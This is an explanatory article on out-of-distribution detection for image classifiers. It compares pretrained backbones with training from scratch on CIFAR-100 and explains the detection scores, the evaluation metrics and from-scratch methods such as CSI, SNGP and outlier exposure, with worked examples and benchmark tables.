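# Out-of-distribution detection: large pretrained networks or training from scratch on small labelled datasets

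## The task, the scores and the sources of features

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Its developers train it on labelled examples and usually test it on more pictures from the same categories, so the test doesn't measure how it handles the other inputs it will receive in use. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs outside what the classifier was built for, so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic system that confidently misdiagnoses a disease missing from its training data.

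Some researchers rely on a large network pretrained on millions of general images, while others argue that a modest labelled dataset is enough for a good detector. Both groups use the same few scores and metrics but do not always define them in the same way, so some published numbers cannot be compared without knowing which definitions each paper uses.

### Why a network can be confident about something it has never seen

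CIFAR-100 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in 100 everyday categories, such as flowers, fish, trees, household devices and vehicles. It has 50,000 training images, 500 per category, and 10,000 test images. The categories include rocket but not airplane. What happens when a classifier trained on this dataset receives a photograph of an airplane?

The classifier has two parts. The backbone turns a picture $x$ into a vector of features $f(x)$, typically several hundred numbers. A final layer turns the features into one number per category, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

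$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{100} e^{z_j}}$$

These hundred probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows. There is no "none of these" category, so for a picture of an airplane, all the probability has to go to sunflowers, turtles, rockets and the other categories. An even spread would give each category 1%, but networks rarely produce one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute this to the exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. If 99 logits are 0 and the logit for rocket is 5, rocket gets a probability of 60%. If the logit for rocket is 8 instead, it gets 97%.

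Training also encourages high confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident about them. The ordinary loss does not measure how the network handles images from outside the listed classes.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common family of networks can become arbitrarily confident as an input is scaled up. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant inside each. An input multiplied by ever larger factors eventually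 enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at its own constant rate, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and the top probability approaches 100%. The proof needs only a mild condition on the weights and covers almost every starting input. It does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum.

For photographs there are measurements. Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-100 network, which was wrong on 32% of its test images. Its average top probability was 75.1% on those test images and 56.0% on pictures from CIFAR-10, a sister dataset whose ten categories include airplane. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 57.0%. So the network is much too confident about things outside its list, yet somewhat less confident than it is about things on it. Detection lives off that gap. Hendrycks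 and Gimpel saw the same pattern in a classifier of handwritten digits: random noise received an average top probability of 91%, and most of the noise still ranked below most of the real digits. (Researchers dispute whether such a gap measures unfamiliarity at all or only something that tends to accompany it.)

### In-distribution, near and far

An in-distribution (ID) input is the kind the classifier was trained to handle, which in most benchmarks means that its true category is one of the classifier's categories. Any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD). The distinction depends on content rather than image quality. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2024), a widely used benchmark suite, Zhang, Yang and colleagues count a blurry dog as ID for any classifier with a dog category. They also give a general definition, under which one distribution is OOD relative to another if some region of possible inputs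 and labels contains nearly all of the first distribution's probability and almost none of the second's.

OOD detection is easy to confuse with two related problems. The first is misclassification detection, which means finding a classifier's errors on ID inputs, such as a wolf labelled as a fox. The second is classifying familiar categories in an unfamiliar style or setting, such as sketches. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) uses "OOD accuracy" to mean how often a network classifies such inputs correctly. The network should give an answer for these inputs, whereas OOD detection aims to find inputs for which it should decline to answer.

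Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training categories, which makes them harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from those categories. The usual near-OOD test for a CIFAR-100 classifier is CIFAR-10, which has the same sort of photographs but of different objects: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The usual far-OOD test is SVHN. Zhang and colleagues add Tiny ImageNet, another set of object photographs, to the near group, and handwritten digits, textures and scenery to the far group. They first removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenery set because these overlapped with CIFAR categories.

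The boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD data is less firm than the two labels suggest. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near-OOD samples as semantically or visually closer to the training classes, but a sample can be close in one way and not the other. When the training set is the 1,000-category ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found no clear line by content, so they sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. They classed SSB-hard and NINCO as near, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far. Near-OOD data is therefore harder by construction on that benchmark, whereas on CIFAR its greater difficulty is an empirical finding.

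Most of the evidence concerns photographs, but two near-OOD benchmarks that use text and DNA sequences also recur. In the text benchmark, CLINC, a classifier sorts users' requests by intent and has to detect requests that fit no known intent. The other is a genomics benchmark. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) uses both.

### The scores

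A post-hoc score is a number computed from an already trained network that measures how familiar an input looks. All post-hoc scores use the same decision rule, which accepts the input as ID if its score $S(x)$ is at least some threshold $\lambda$ and otherwise treats it as OOD. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) states this rule and compares 21 such scores. Most of the argument over pretraining concerns four scores and one variant. In each formula below, a higher score means a more familiar input, so distances carry a minus sign.

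**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel. It takes the probability of the top category:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

**Class-wise Mahalanobis distance** ignores the final layer and works on the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the training images of each category as a cloud of points in feature space. Each cloud has its own centre, and all share one shape. With $N$ training images, of which $N_c$ belong to category $c$:

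$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

$$S_{\text{class}}(x) = -\min_c \, (f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ distinguishes this from ordinary distance by dividing each squared displacement by the training data's variance in that direction. If the features have variance 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, a step of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance along the first and 16 along the second. An airplane's features therefore count as unusual mainly when they differ from the rockets' features in a direction where rockets vary little.

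**Label-free Mahalanobis distance** replaces the hundred clouds with one. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, use a single mean and a single covariance for all training images, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, which keeps the inversion stable:

$$\mu_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f(x_i)-\mu_0)(f(x_i)-\mu_0)^{\top} + \lambda I$$

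$$S_{\text{global}}(x) = -(f(x)-\mu_0)^{\top}\,\Sigma_0^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_0)$$

(Here $\lambda$ is the size of that added term, not the threshold.) Ren and colleagues' relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the single-cloud distance, computed without the added term, from the distance to the nearest category. This cancels the contribution of directions in which all images, familiar or not, look much the same.

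**Nearest-neighbour distance** does away with clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length one and measure how far the new input lies from its $k$-th closest training image:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad u = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert_2}$$

For CIFAR-100 they set $k = 200$. They criticise the Mahalanobis score for assuming that the features of each class are normally distributed, and the features failed their tests for normality. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, with both thresholds set to accept 95% of ID images, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 29% of OOD images on average, against 38% for the class-wise Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score's error rate varied widely between OOD datasets, with 9% on house numbers and 84% on photographs of scenery. The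 result of a backbone comparison that uses a single score can therefore depend partly on that score.

| Score | Uses category labels? | Needs a trained final layer? |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Yes, to train the final layer | Yes |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | Yes, for the class means | No |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Yes, for the class means | No |
| Label-free Mahalanobis | No | No |
| Nearest neighbour | No | No |

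The table covers only how the score is computed. A nearest-neighbour score uses no labels, but the backbone that produces the features may have been trained with them, and that appears to help. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) compares nearest-neighbour scores on CIFAR features learned with and without labels, and the features learned with labels usually perform better.

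### Measuring a detector

Suppose the CIFAR-100 classifier receives ten pictures, six of them ID and four OOD. The values are invented.

| Picture | Status | Top probability (MSP) | Right category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower | ID | 0.95 | Yes |
| Turtle | ID | 0.90 | Yes |
| Wolf | ID | 0.85 | No |
| Lamp | ID | 0.75 | Yes |
| Beetle | ID | 0.65 | No |
| Pear | ID | 0.55 | No |
| Airplane | OOD | 0.88 | – |
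| Dog | OOD | 0.60 | – |
| Ship | OOD | 0.50 | – |
| Frog | OOD | 0.35 | – |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input is scored as less familiar than a random ID input. Six ID and four OOD pictures make 24 pairs. Two ID pictures score above the airplane, five above the dog, and all six above the ship and the frog. The ID picture therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 79%, compared with 50% for random scoring.

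Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sorted a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 pictures themselves and estimated human performance at 96%. The task was easier because they had to remember only the ten CIFAR-10 categories. Using MSP, the ordinary network from Hein and colleagues reached 71.8% on the same pairing and 71.0% on house numbers. Far-OOD inputs are therefore not necessarily easier for every score.

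FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Accepting five of the six ID pictures would be only 83%, so the threshold here has to drop to the pear's score of 0.55 to accept all six. Two of the four OOD pictures, the airplane and the dog, also pass at that threshold, which gives an FPR95 of 50%. A few low-scoring ID inputs can largely determine FPR95. If the pear had scored 0.30, FPR95 would have risen to 100%, while AUROC would have fallen from 79% to 71%.

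Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are, so users have to consider that separately. If ten of 1,000 pictures show unknown objects, a detector with an FPR95 of 50% catches five of the ten and also rejects about 50 of the 990 familiar pictures.

Papers differ on which class they call "positive", which affects FPR95. Sun and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Lee and colleagues do the same but report the share of OOD inputs caught, so FPR95 is 100% minus their figure. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their "FPR@95" is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the toy example, catching all four OOD pictures requires a threshold above 0.88. That threshold rejects four of the six ID pictures (the wolf, the lamp, the beetle and the pear), or 67%, whereas FPR95 was 50%. Converting one measure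 to the other requires the underlying scores. Swapping the two classes doesn't change AUROC, however.

Calibration error concerns something else, namely whether stated probabilities match how often the classifier is right. In the definition from Guo and colleagues, a perfectly calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence gets 80 of them right. To measure the shortfall, they sort $n$ predictions into $M$ equally wide confidence bins $B_m$ and average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

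$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Only the six ID pictures have a right answer, so the calculation uses only those. With five confidence bins, the sunflower, turtle and wolf fall in the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is two thirds, a gap of 0.23. The lamp and beetle share a bin with a gap of 0.20. The pear is misclassified and alone in its bin, which has a gap of 0.55. Weighted by each bin's share of the pictures (three sixths, two sixths and one sixth), the gaps average 27.5%.

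A network can be good at OOD detection but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving all ten probabilities in the table leaves AUROC and FPR95 unchanged, because the order stays the same, but lowers the calibration error to about 11%. A well-calibrated classifier may still fail to tell an airplane from a rocket, because calibration on ID pictures does not involve airplanes.

### Four ways to obtain the features

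All of these scores depend on the backbone, and there are four common ways to get one.

Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only the target dataset, here the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images. The alternative is to pretrain the backbone on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it, which means continuing to train all the weights on the target data. Kumar and colleagues note that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss and differ only in their initial weights. Any difference in detection between two otherwise identical networks must therefore come from the initial weights and how training changes them.

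Linear probing keeps the pretrained backbone fixed and trains only a new final layer. Fine-tuning a mid-sized vision transformer, a common type of image network, adjusts about 86 million weights, while a linear layer from its 768 features to 100 categories has about 77,000. The last option is to train nothing and instead run the ID images through the frozen backbone, store their features, and compare the features of new inputs with them.

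Linear probing gives the same distance scores as a wholly frozen network, because it adds a layer on top of the features without changing them. The new layer is a classifier, so it also makes MSP available. Ren and colleagues could not compute MSP on their untuned networks because those networks had no classifier. Even on frozen features, a class-wise Mahalanobis score needs a category label for every reference image.

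### Where pretrained networks come from

Four pretraining sources come up again and again.

ImageNet-1k has about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories, according to the survey volume *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). It is a subset of ImageNet-21k, which has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021). Many of those categories hold few pictures. The 2021 paper's cleaning step removed invalid categories, which made up about half of the total but held only 13% of the images.

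OpenAI trained CLIP on image captions instead of category labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes the training set as 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. Because CLIP matches images to text, it can classify images and produce a softmax score from only a list of category names, without labelled images.

Meta's DINO uses neither labels nor captions. It trains one network to reproduce the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on a different crop of the same picture. The original version learned from ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 used 142 million curated images, roughly 100 million of them chosen for their similarity to ImageNet, and *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) infers that few if any were medical scans. DINOv3 used 1.689 billion images from public Instagram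 posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of ultrasound images. That is over 30,000 images for every one in the CIFAR-100 training set. DINOv3's developers trained a model with 7 billion weights and distilled it into smaller ones.

When pretraining collections are this large, a class that is absent from the labelled dataset may still have appeared in pretraining. For example, ImageNet-1k has a category for airliners, so a backbone pretrained on it and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 has already been trained on many images of aircraft, even though airplane is not a CIFAR-100 class and therefore counts as OOD. This is pretraining exposure, the presence in the pretraining data of classes or images later used as OOD tests. It differs from outlier exposure, in which developers deliberately train the classifier to give low confidence to known outliers. Pretraining exposure is usually unintentional,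 and it doesn't teach the network to reject airplanes.

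## The case for training from scratch on the target data

A well-known challenge to pretraining comes from object detection, in which a network draws boxes around the familiar objects in a picture and names them. The task does not involve detecting unfamiliar inputs. Most developers used to start from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) instead trained standard networks from random weights on COCO, a collection of about 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes with boxes around the objects.

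Kaiming He and colleagues changed only two things to train object detectors from scratch. Detectors work on large pictures, so only a few fit into each training step, and the usual way of normalising a network's activations works badly with so few. The researchers switched to normalisation methods that avoid this problem, and they trained for longer. After 180,000 steps, a typical length for fine-tuning, the network trained from scratch had an average precision (a score out of 100 for well-placed, correctly named boxes) of 36.8, against 40.3 for the pretrained one. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.3 and 41.1.

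Tripling the training is fair because pretraining takes time too. Pretraining typically runs through 1.28 million ImageNet pictures about 100 times, or 128 million viewings, while 540,000 steps on COCO come to fewer than 9 million. The totals are similar only if one counts pixels, because the COCO pictures are much larger. He and colleagues concluded that pretraining mainly speeds up learning. It supplies edge and texture features that a network can also learn from the target data, given enough steps.

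The result held with less data. On 10,000 COCO images, under a tenth of the set, the network trained from scratch scored 25.9 and the pretrained one 26.0, even though He et al. had tuned the training settings for the pretrained network. Training from scratch fell behind on smaller subsets and on PASCAL VOC, an older dataset, where it scored 77.6 against 82.7 despite having 15,000 training images. He et al. suspect that VOC has too few objects, with 2.3 per image against about seven in COCO. By that count, 10,000 COCO images contain about 70,000 labelled objects and the VOC training set about 35,000. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 images of one object each, which puts it between VOC, where training from scratch fell behind, and the 10,000-image COCO subset, where it caught up.

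These experiments tested networks only on familiar categories. They suggest that a network trained from scratch can classify as well as a pretrained one, but they don't show whether it can detect unfamiliar objects as well, such as an airplane among rockets. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues soon replied that pretraining improves robustness and uncertainty estimates even where it leaves accuracy unchanged.

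OOD researchers mostly trained their networks from scratch. For the CIFAR benchmarks in OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small image network with about 11 million weights, on the target images alone. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) is one of the papers that still test new scores on the networks Zhang and colleagues released. The rationale for training from scratch is that if a benchmark is supposed to measure how a detector handles unknown classes, the network should not have been trained on those classes.

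### A classifier with a score on top

The simplest method adds a post-hoc score to an ordinary classifier. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs for 100 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128, or about 39,000 steps on CIFAR-100. They did this three times from different random weights and averaged the results. The networks classified 77% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly.

With MSP as the score, these networks separate CIFAR-100 images from near-OOD images with an average AUROC of 80.3% across two datasets. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports 78.5% on CIFAR-10 and 82.1% on Tiny ImageNet. MSP did no better on the four far-OOD datasets, where its AUROC was between 76% and 79%.

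Ordinary training may work poorly for out-of-distribution detection because it rewards only features that separate the listed categories from each other. If a network can tell rockets from the other 99 categories by their shape and the sky behind them, it doesn't need a feature that responds to wings, so an airplane may produce much the same features as a rocket. The other from-scratch methods are designed to make the network learn more about the target images than their labels require.

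One recent attempt uses the order of the logits. A rocket picture gives its highest logit to rocket, but the other 99 logits also tend to follow a typical order, with similar categories near the top. Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), in *RankOOD*, extract this order for each class from a first classifier and then train a new one to reproduce it. For CIFAR-100 they use the ten highest and ten lowest places. An airplane may still get a high logit for rocket, but it is less likely to put the remaining categories in the rocket order, and the score penalises such departures. (They call their ResNet-18 "pretrained", apparently in the sense that the first classifier has already learned from the target images.)

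### Contrastive training and rotated copies

Contrastive training drops the labels and teaches the network to recognise individual pictures. In SimCLR, the most common version, each picture in a batch yields two altered views, for example two different crops with changed colours. The network has to match each view $v$ with its partner $v^+$ among all the other views in the batch:

$$\ell(v, v^+) = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(v, v^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{v' \neq v} \exp(\text{sim}(v, v')/\tau)}$$

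Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls as partners become more similar and non-partners become less similar.

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, added a twist. Researchers already knew that rotated copies made poor partners in SimCLR, because matching them teaches the network to ignore orientation. CSI treats them as different objects instead. It turns each picture by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, puts all four copies into the batch, and makes two views of each. For any one view, the batch then contains one partner and six views of the same photograph turned another way, which the network must push away along with all the other photographs. A second term asks the network to say which rotation it has received:

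$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSI}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimCLR}}\left(B_{0} \cup B_{90} \cup B_{180} \cup B_{270}\right) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rotation}}$$

$B_{90}$ is the batch turned by 90°, and so on. With $\tau = 0.5$, a partner with similarity 0.9 and, for simplicity, a single rotated view with similarity 0.8, the loss is $-\log(e^{1.8}/(e^{1.8}+e^{1.6})) \approx 0.60$. If training reduces the rotated view's similarity to 0, the loss drops to 0.15. To do this, the network needs features that respond to how a normal picture of this kind looks, including which way up it is.

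CSI's detection score is the cosine similarity to the nearest training image multiplied by the length of the feature vector, which tends to be greater for inputs that resemble the training data. CSI computes this for all four rotations of the input and adds a measure of how strongly the network predicts the correct rotation.

Tack and colleagues tested the idea by treating one CIFAR-10 category as familiar and the other nine as OOD. Plain SimCLR reached an average AUROC of 87.9%. Using rotated copies as positive pairs lowered this to 76.5%, while the full CSI method raised it to 94.3%. CSI features were no better for ordinary classification, where a linear classifier reached 90.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with them and 90.5% with SimCLR features. This is some of the best evidence for training from scratch, because it shows that training designed for detection can greatly improve it without outside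 data or better classification. Researchers who use a backbone already pretrained for general use can't choose its training objective in this way.

Whether an altered copy of an image is a useful stand-in for an unfamiliar object depends on the data. Fabric looks much the same when rotated, so a rotated picture of it is a poor stand-in. On a texture dataset, detection was worse with rotation than with plain SimCLR, and adding noise worked better. Choosing the alteration therefore requires knowledge of the target data.

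Contrastive training also does much better on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) trained a ResNet-50 with the SimCLR loss for 500 epochs and scored its features by their Mahalanobis distance to a single cluster. Neither step used labels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as OOD, this gave 90.6%, matching a supervised network scored the same way. With the datasets swapped, it gave 69.6%, well above the 55.3% of the supervised network with the Mahalanobis score, but below the 78.0% they list for a supervised network with plain MSP.

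Adding labels to contrastive training raised its score on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 to about that of MSP. In 2020, Jim Winkens and colleagues combined the ordinary classification loss with a contrastive one. Sehwag and colleagues put the labels into the contrastive loss itself, by treating pictures of the same category as matching pairs. According to the SSD paper, both approaches reached 78.3%, 0.3 points more than MSP, though Winkens and colleagues needed a network four times as wide. The benefit was much larger on house numbers, where the labelled version of SSD reached 98.2% and MSP 78.9%. Contrastive training on the target data therefore seems to help mostly with inputs that look different, and only a little with new objects in the same kind of photograph.

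### Distance-aware networks

A third family of methods changes the network so that its confidence has to fall as inputs move away from the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which makes two changes to an ordinary classifier.

One change keeps the backbone from mapping different inputs to the same features. In a residual network, each block adds a correction $g(h)$ to its input $h$. Spectral normalisation limits the weights so that a correction cannot stretch distances too much. If it stretches them by at most a factor $\alpha < 1$, then for any two inputs $a$ and $b$ to the block:

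$$(1-\alpha)\,\lVert a-b \rVert \;\le\; \lVert (a+g(a)) - (b+g(b)) \rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\lVert a-b \rVert$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the block's outputs for two inputs are at least half as far apart as the inputs themselves. An ordinary network has no such guarantee and can map an airplane and a rocket to the same point.

The other change replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance along with each prediction. SNGP passes the features through a fixed layer of random cosine functions, $\phi(x)$, and learns weights on top. The variance has roughly this form, where the $w_i$ are positive weights and the sum runs over the training images:

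$$\sigma^2(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Big(I + \sum_i w_i\, \phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top\Big)^{-1} \phi(x)$$

Each training image adds to the matrix in the brackets. The variance becomes small in directions that the training images cover and stays large elsewhere, much as a Mahalanobis distance is large in directions where the training data vary little. SNGP then divides the logits by a number that grows with the variance. In the earlier softmax example, a variance large enough to halve the logits would cut the probability of rocket from 60% to 11%.

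SNGP addresses the cause of the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. It also adds little computation at test time, since the network runs once per picture, whereas the common alternative of averaging several separately trained networks requires running all of them. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later account of the method, reports that SNGP keeps the accuracy of an ordinary network and improves both calibration and OOD detection. However, preserving distance is useful only if the distance is meaningful. Two photographs can be far apart because one shows an airplane or because one has a darker sky, and the guarantee applies equally to both kinds of difference.

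### The 85% record

*Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) took a fourth approach and reported an AUROC of 85.6% on the hard pairing of CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the highest figure for a model trained from scratch. A year later, Fort and colleagues treated 85% as the best previous result.

Their system, OpenHybrid, trains a classifier and a density estimator on the same features. The density estimator is a flow, an invertible network $D$ that maps the features to a simple distribution such as a standard normal one. Because the mapping is invertible, the density of a feature vector $f(x)$ follows from the change-of-variables formula:

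$$\log p(f(x)) = \log p_0\big(D(f(x))\big) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial D(f(x))}{\partial f(x)} \right|$$

where $p_0$ is the simple distribution. The system rejects an input when this density is too low. The total loss is the ordinary classification loss plus the average negative log-density of the training images, so the features have to serve both purposes at once.

Earlier flows worked directly on pixels and, when trained on CIFAR-10, gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. OpenHybrid, which works on learned features, did not have this problem and reached an AUROC of 99.8% on that pairing. Training its parts together also helped. On a version of CIFAR-10 with some classes held out, training the backbone and classifier first, freezing them and then adding the flow lowered the F-score, which combines errors on known and unknown classes, from 0.865 to 0.791.

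Zhang, Li and colleagues describe no pretraining on outside data for the record result. The "pretrained encoder" in their paper is the frozen variant just described, which had learned from the same target images. They do not explicitly state that the main system started from random weights, but their account of training it end to end on the target images strongly suggests that it did.

OpenHybrid's 85.6% compares well with the results of at least some pretrained systems. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 84.2% on the same pairing for a detector built on CLIP. However, the 85.6% comes from a single paper, and Zhang and colleagues did not rerun OpenHybrid for OpenOOD v1.5. None of the methods they reran without outliers exceeded 81.3% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100.

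### Outlier exposure

All the methods so far try to infer what is unfamiliar from familiar pictures only. Outlier exposure also gives the network examples of unfamiliar ones. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) adds a term to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$ for a separate set of outliers $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}$, which must not overlap with the OOD test data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x'), f(x), y)\big]\Big]$$

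In this formula $f$ stands for the whole model and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. For a classifier with $C$ categories, the added term is usually the cross-entropy between the network's output and an even spread:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p(c \mid x')$$

With 100 categories, the loss is lowest, at $\log 100 \approx 4.61$, when the network gives every category a probability of 1%. If it classifies an outlier as a rocket with 60% confidence and spreads the rest evenly, the loss is 5.46. Training therefore pushes the network towards equal probabilities for the training outliers, in the hope that it will do the same for outliers of other kinds.

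Whether outlier exposure still counts as learning from a small dataset depends on whether the aim is to limit the number of labels or the number of images. It works with random starting weights and adds no labelling work, because the outliers need no category labels. But the outlier sets can be enormous. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) used 8,945,291 outlier images alongside the 50,000 labelled images in each CIFAR dataset, or about 179 for each labelled one. A developer who can collect that many general photographs could also pretrain on them. It seems fairest to call outlier exposure a from-scratch method that uses large general data, and to leave it out when asking what a small labelled dataset can do alone.

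Outlier exposure may also score well partly because the outliers used in training resemble the test data. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues took 597 ImageNet categories as outliers, after removing those related to CIFAR and the 200 categories in Tiny ImageNet. This avoided a problem in the first version of OpenOOD, where the outliers shared categories with the test data, which turned the task into ordinary classification. Even so, Tiny ImageNet is half of the near-OOD test and comes from the same collection of photographs as the outliers. For models trained on CIFAR-100 with outlier exposure, the near-OOD AUROC averaged 88.3% across Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite only 75.7% for CIFAR-10 alone, from the original work on outlier exposure. If the method did about as well on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD, it must have detected Tiny ImageNet almost perfectly. Denipitiyage and colleagues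 likewise warn that results for outlier exposure favour outliers like those in training.

CSI can be seen as a way around this problem, because it makes its outliers by rotating the target data. When Tack and colleagues added real outside images to their contrastive loss, detection got worse. The loss also made the network tell the outliers apart from each other, which detection does not require.

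### Where from-scratch detection stands

The table gives average AUROC in per cent. The figures are from Zhang and colleagues, except those for RankOOD, which are from Denipitiyage and colleagues. LogitNorm fixes the length of the logit vector during training, so that the network cannot lower its loss just by scaling up its logits. G-ODIN computes each logit as a ratio of two learned quantities.

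| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 80.2 | 82.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 96.7 | 78.5 | 81.5 |
| G-ODIN | 89.1 | 95.5 | 77.2 | 85.7 |
| CSI | 89.5 | 92.0 | 71.5 | 66.3 |
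| RankOOD (2025) | 90.2 | 93.2 | 80.7 | 83.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 |

On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories with 5,000 training images each, from-scratch detectors do well, and the better training methods add four to six points to MSP. Results are much weaker on CIFAR-100, which spreads the same number of images over ten times as many categories. Several methods still improve on MSP for far-OOD inputs, but almost none do for near-OOD inputs unless they use outliers. RankOOD beats MSP, which dates from 2016, by 0.4 points. This comparison favours RankOOD, because Denipitiyage and colleagues trained it for 500 epochs and took their baseline figures from networks trained for 100.

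CSI's poor result on CIFAR-100 should be read with caution, because the network classified only 61.6% of test images correctly, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary classifier, and may not have learned the categories well enough for detection to work. Sehwag and colleagues found that training length and batch size matter a lot for contrastive detection of near-OOD images. He and colleagues made a similar point about object detection, where short training runs understated what from-scratch networks could do. A defender of training from scratch could reasonably argue that standard benchmarks stop training too early. But longer training would have to bring a substantial gain to change the conclusion for CIFAR-100, and RankOOD's 500 epochs did not produce one.

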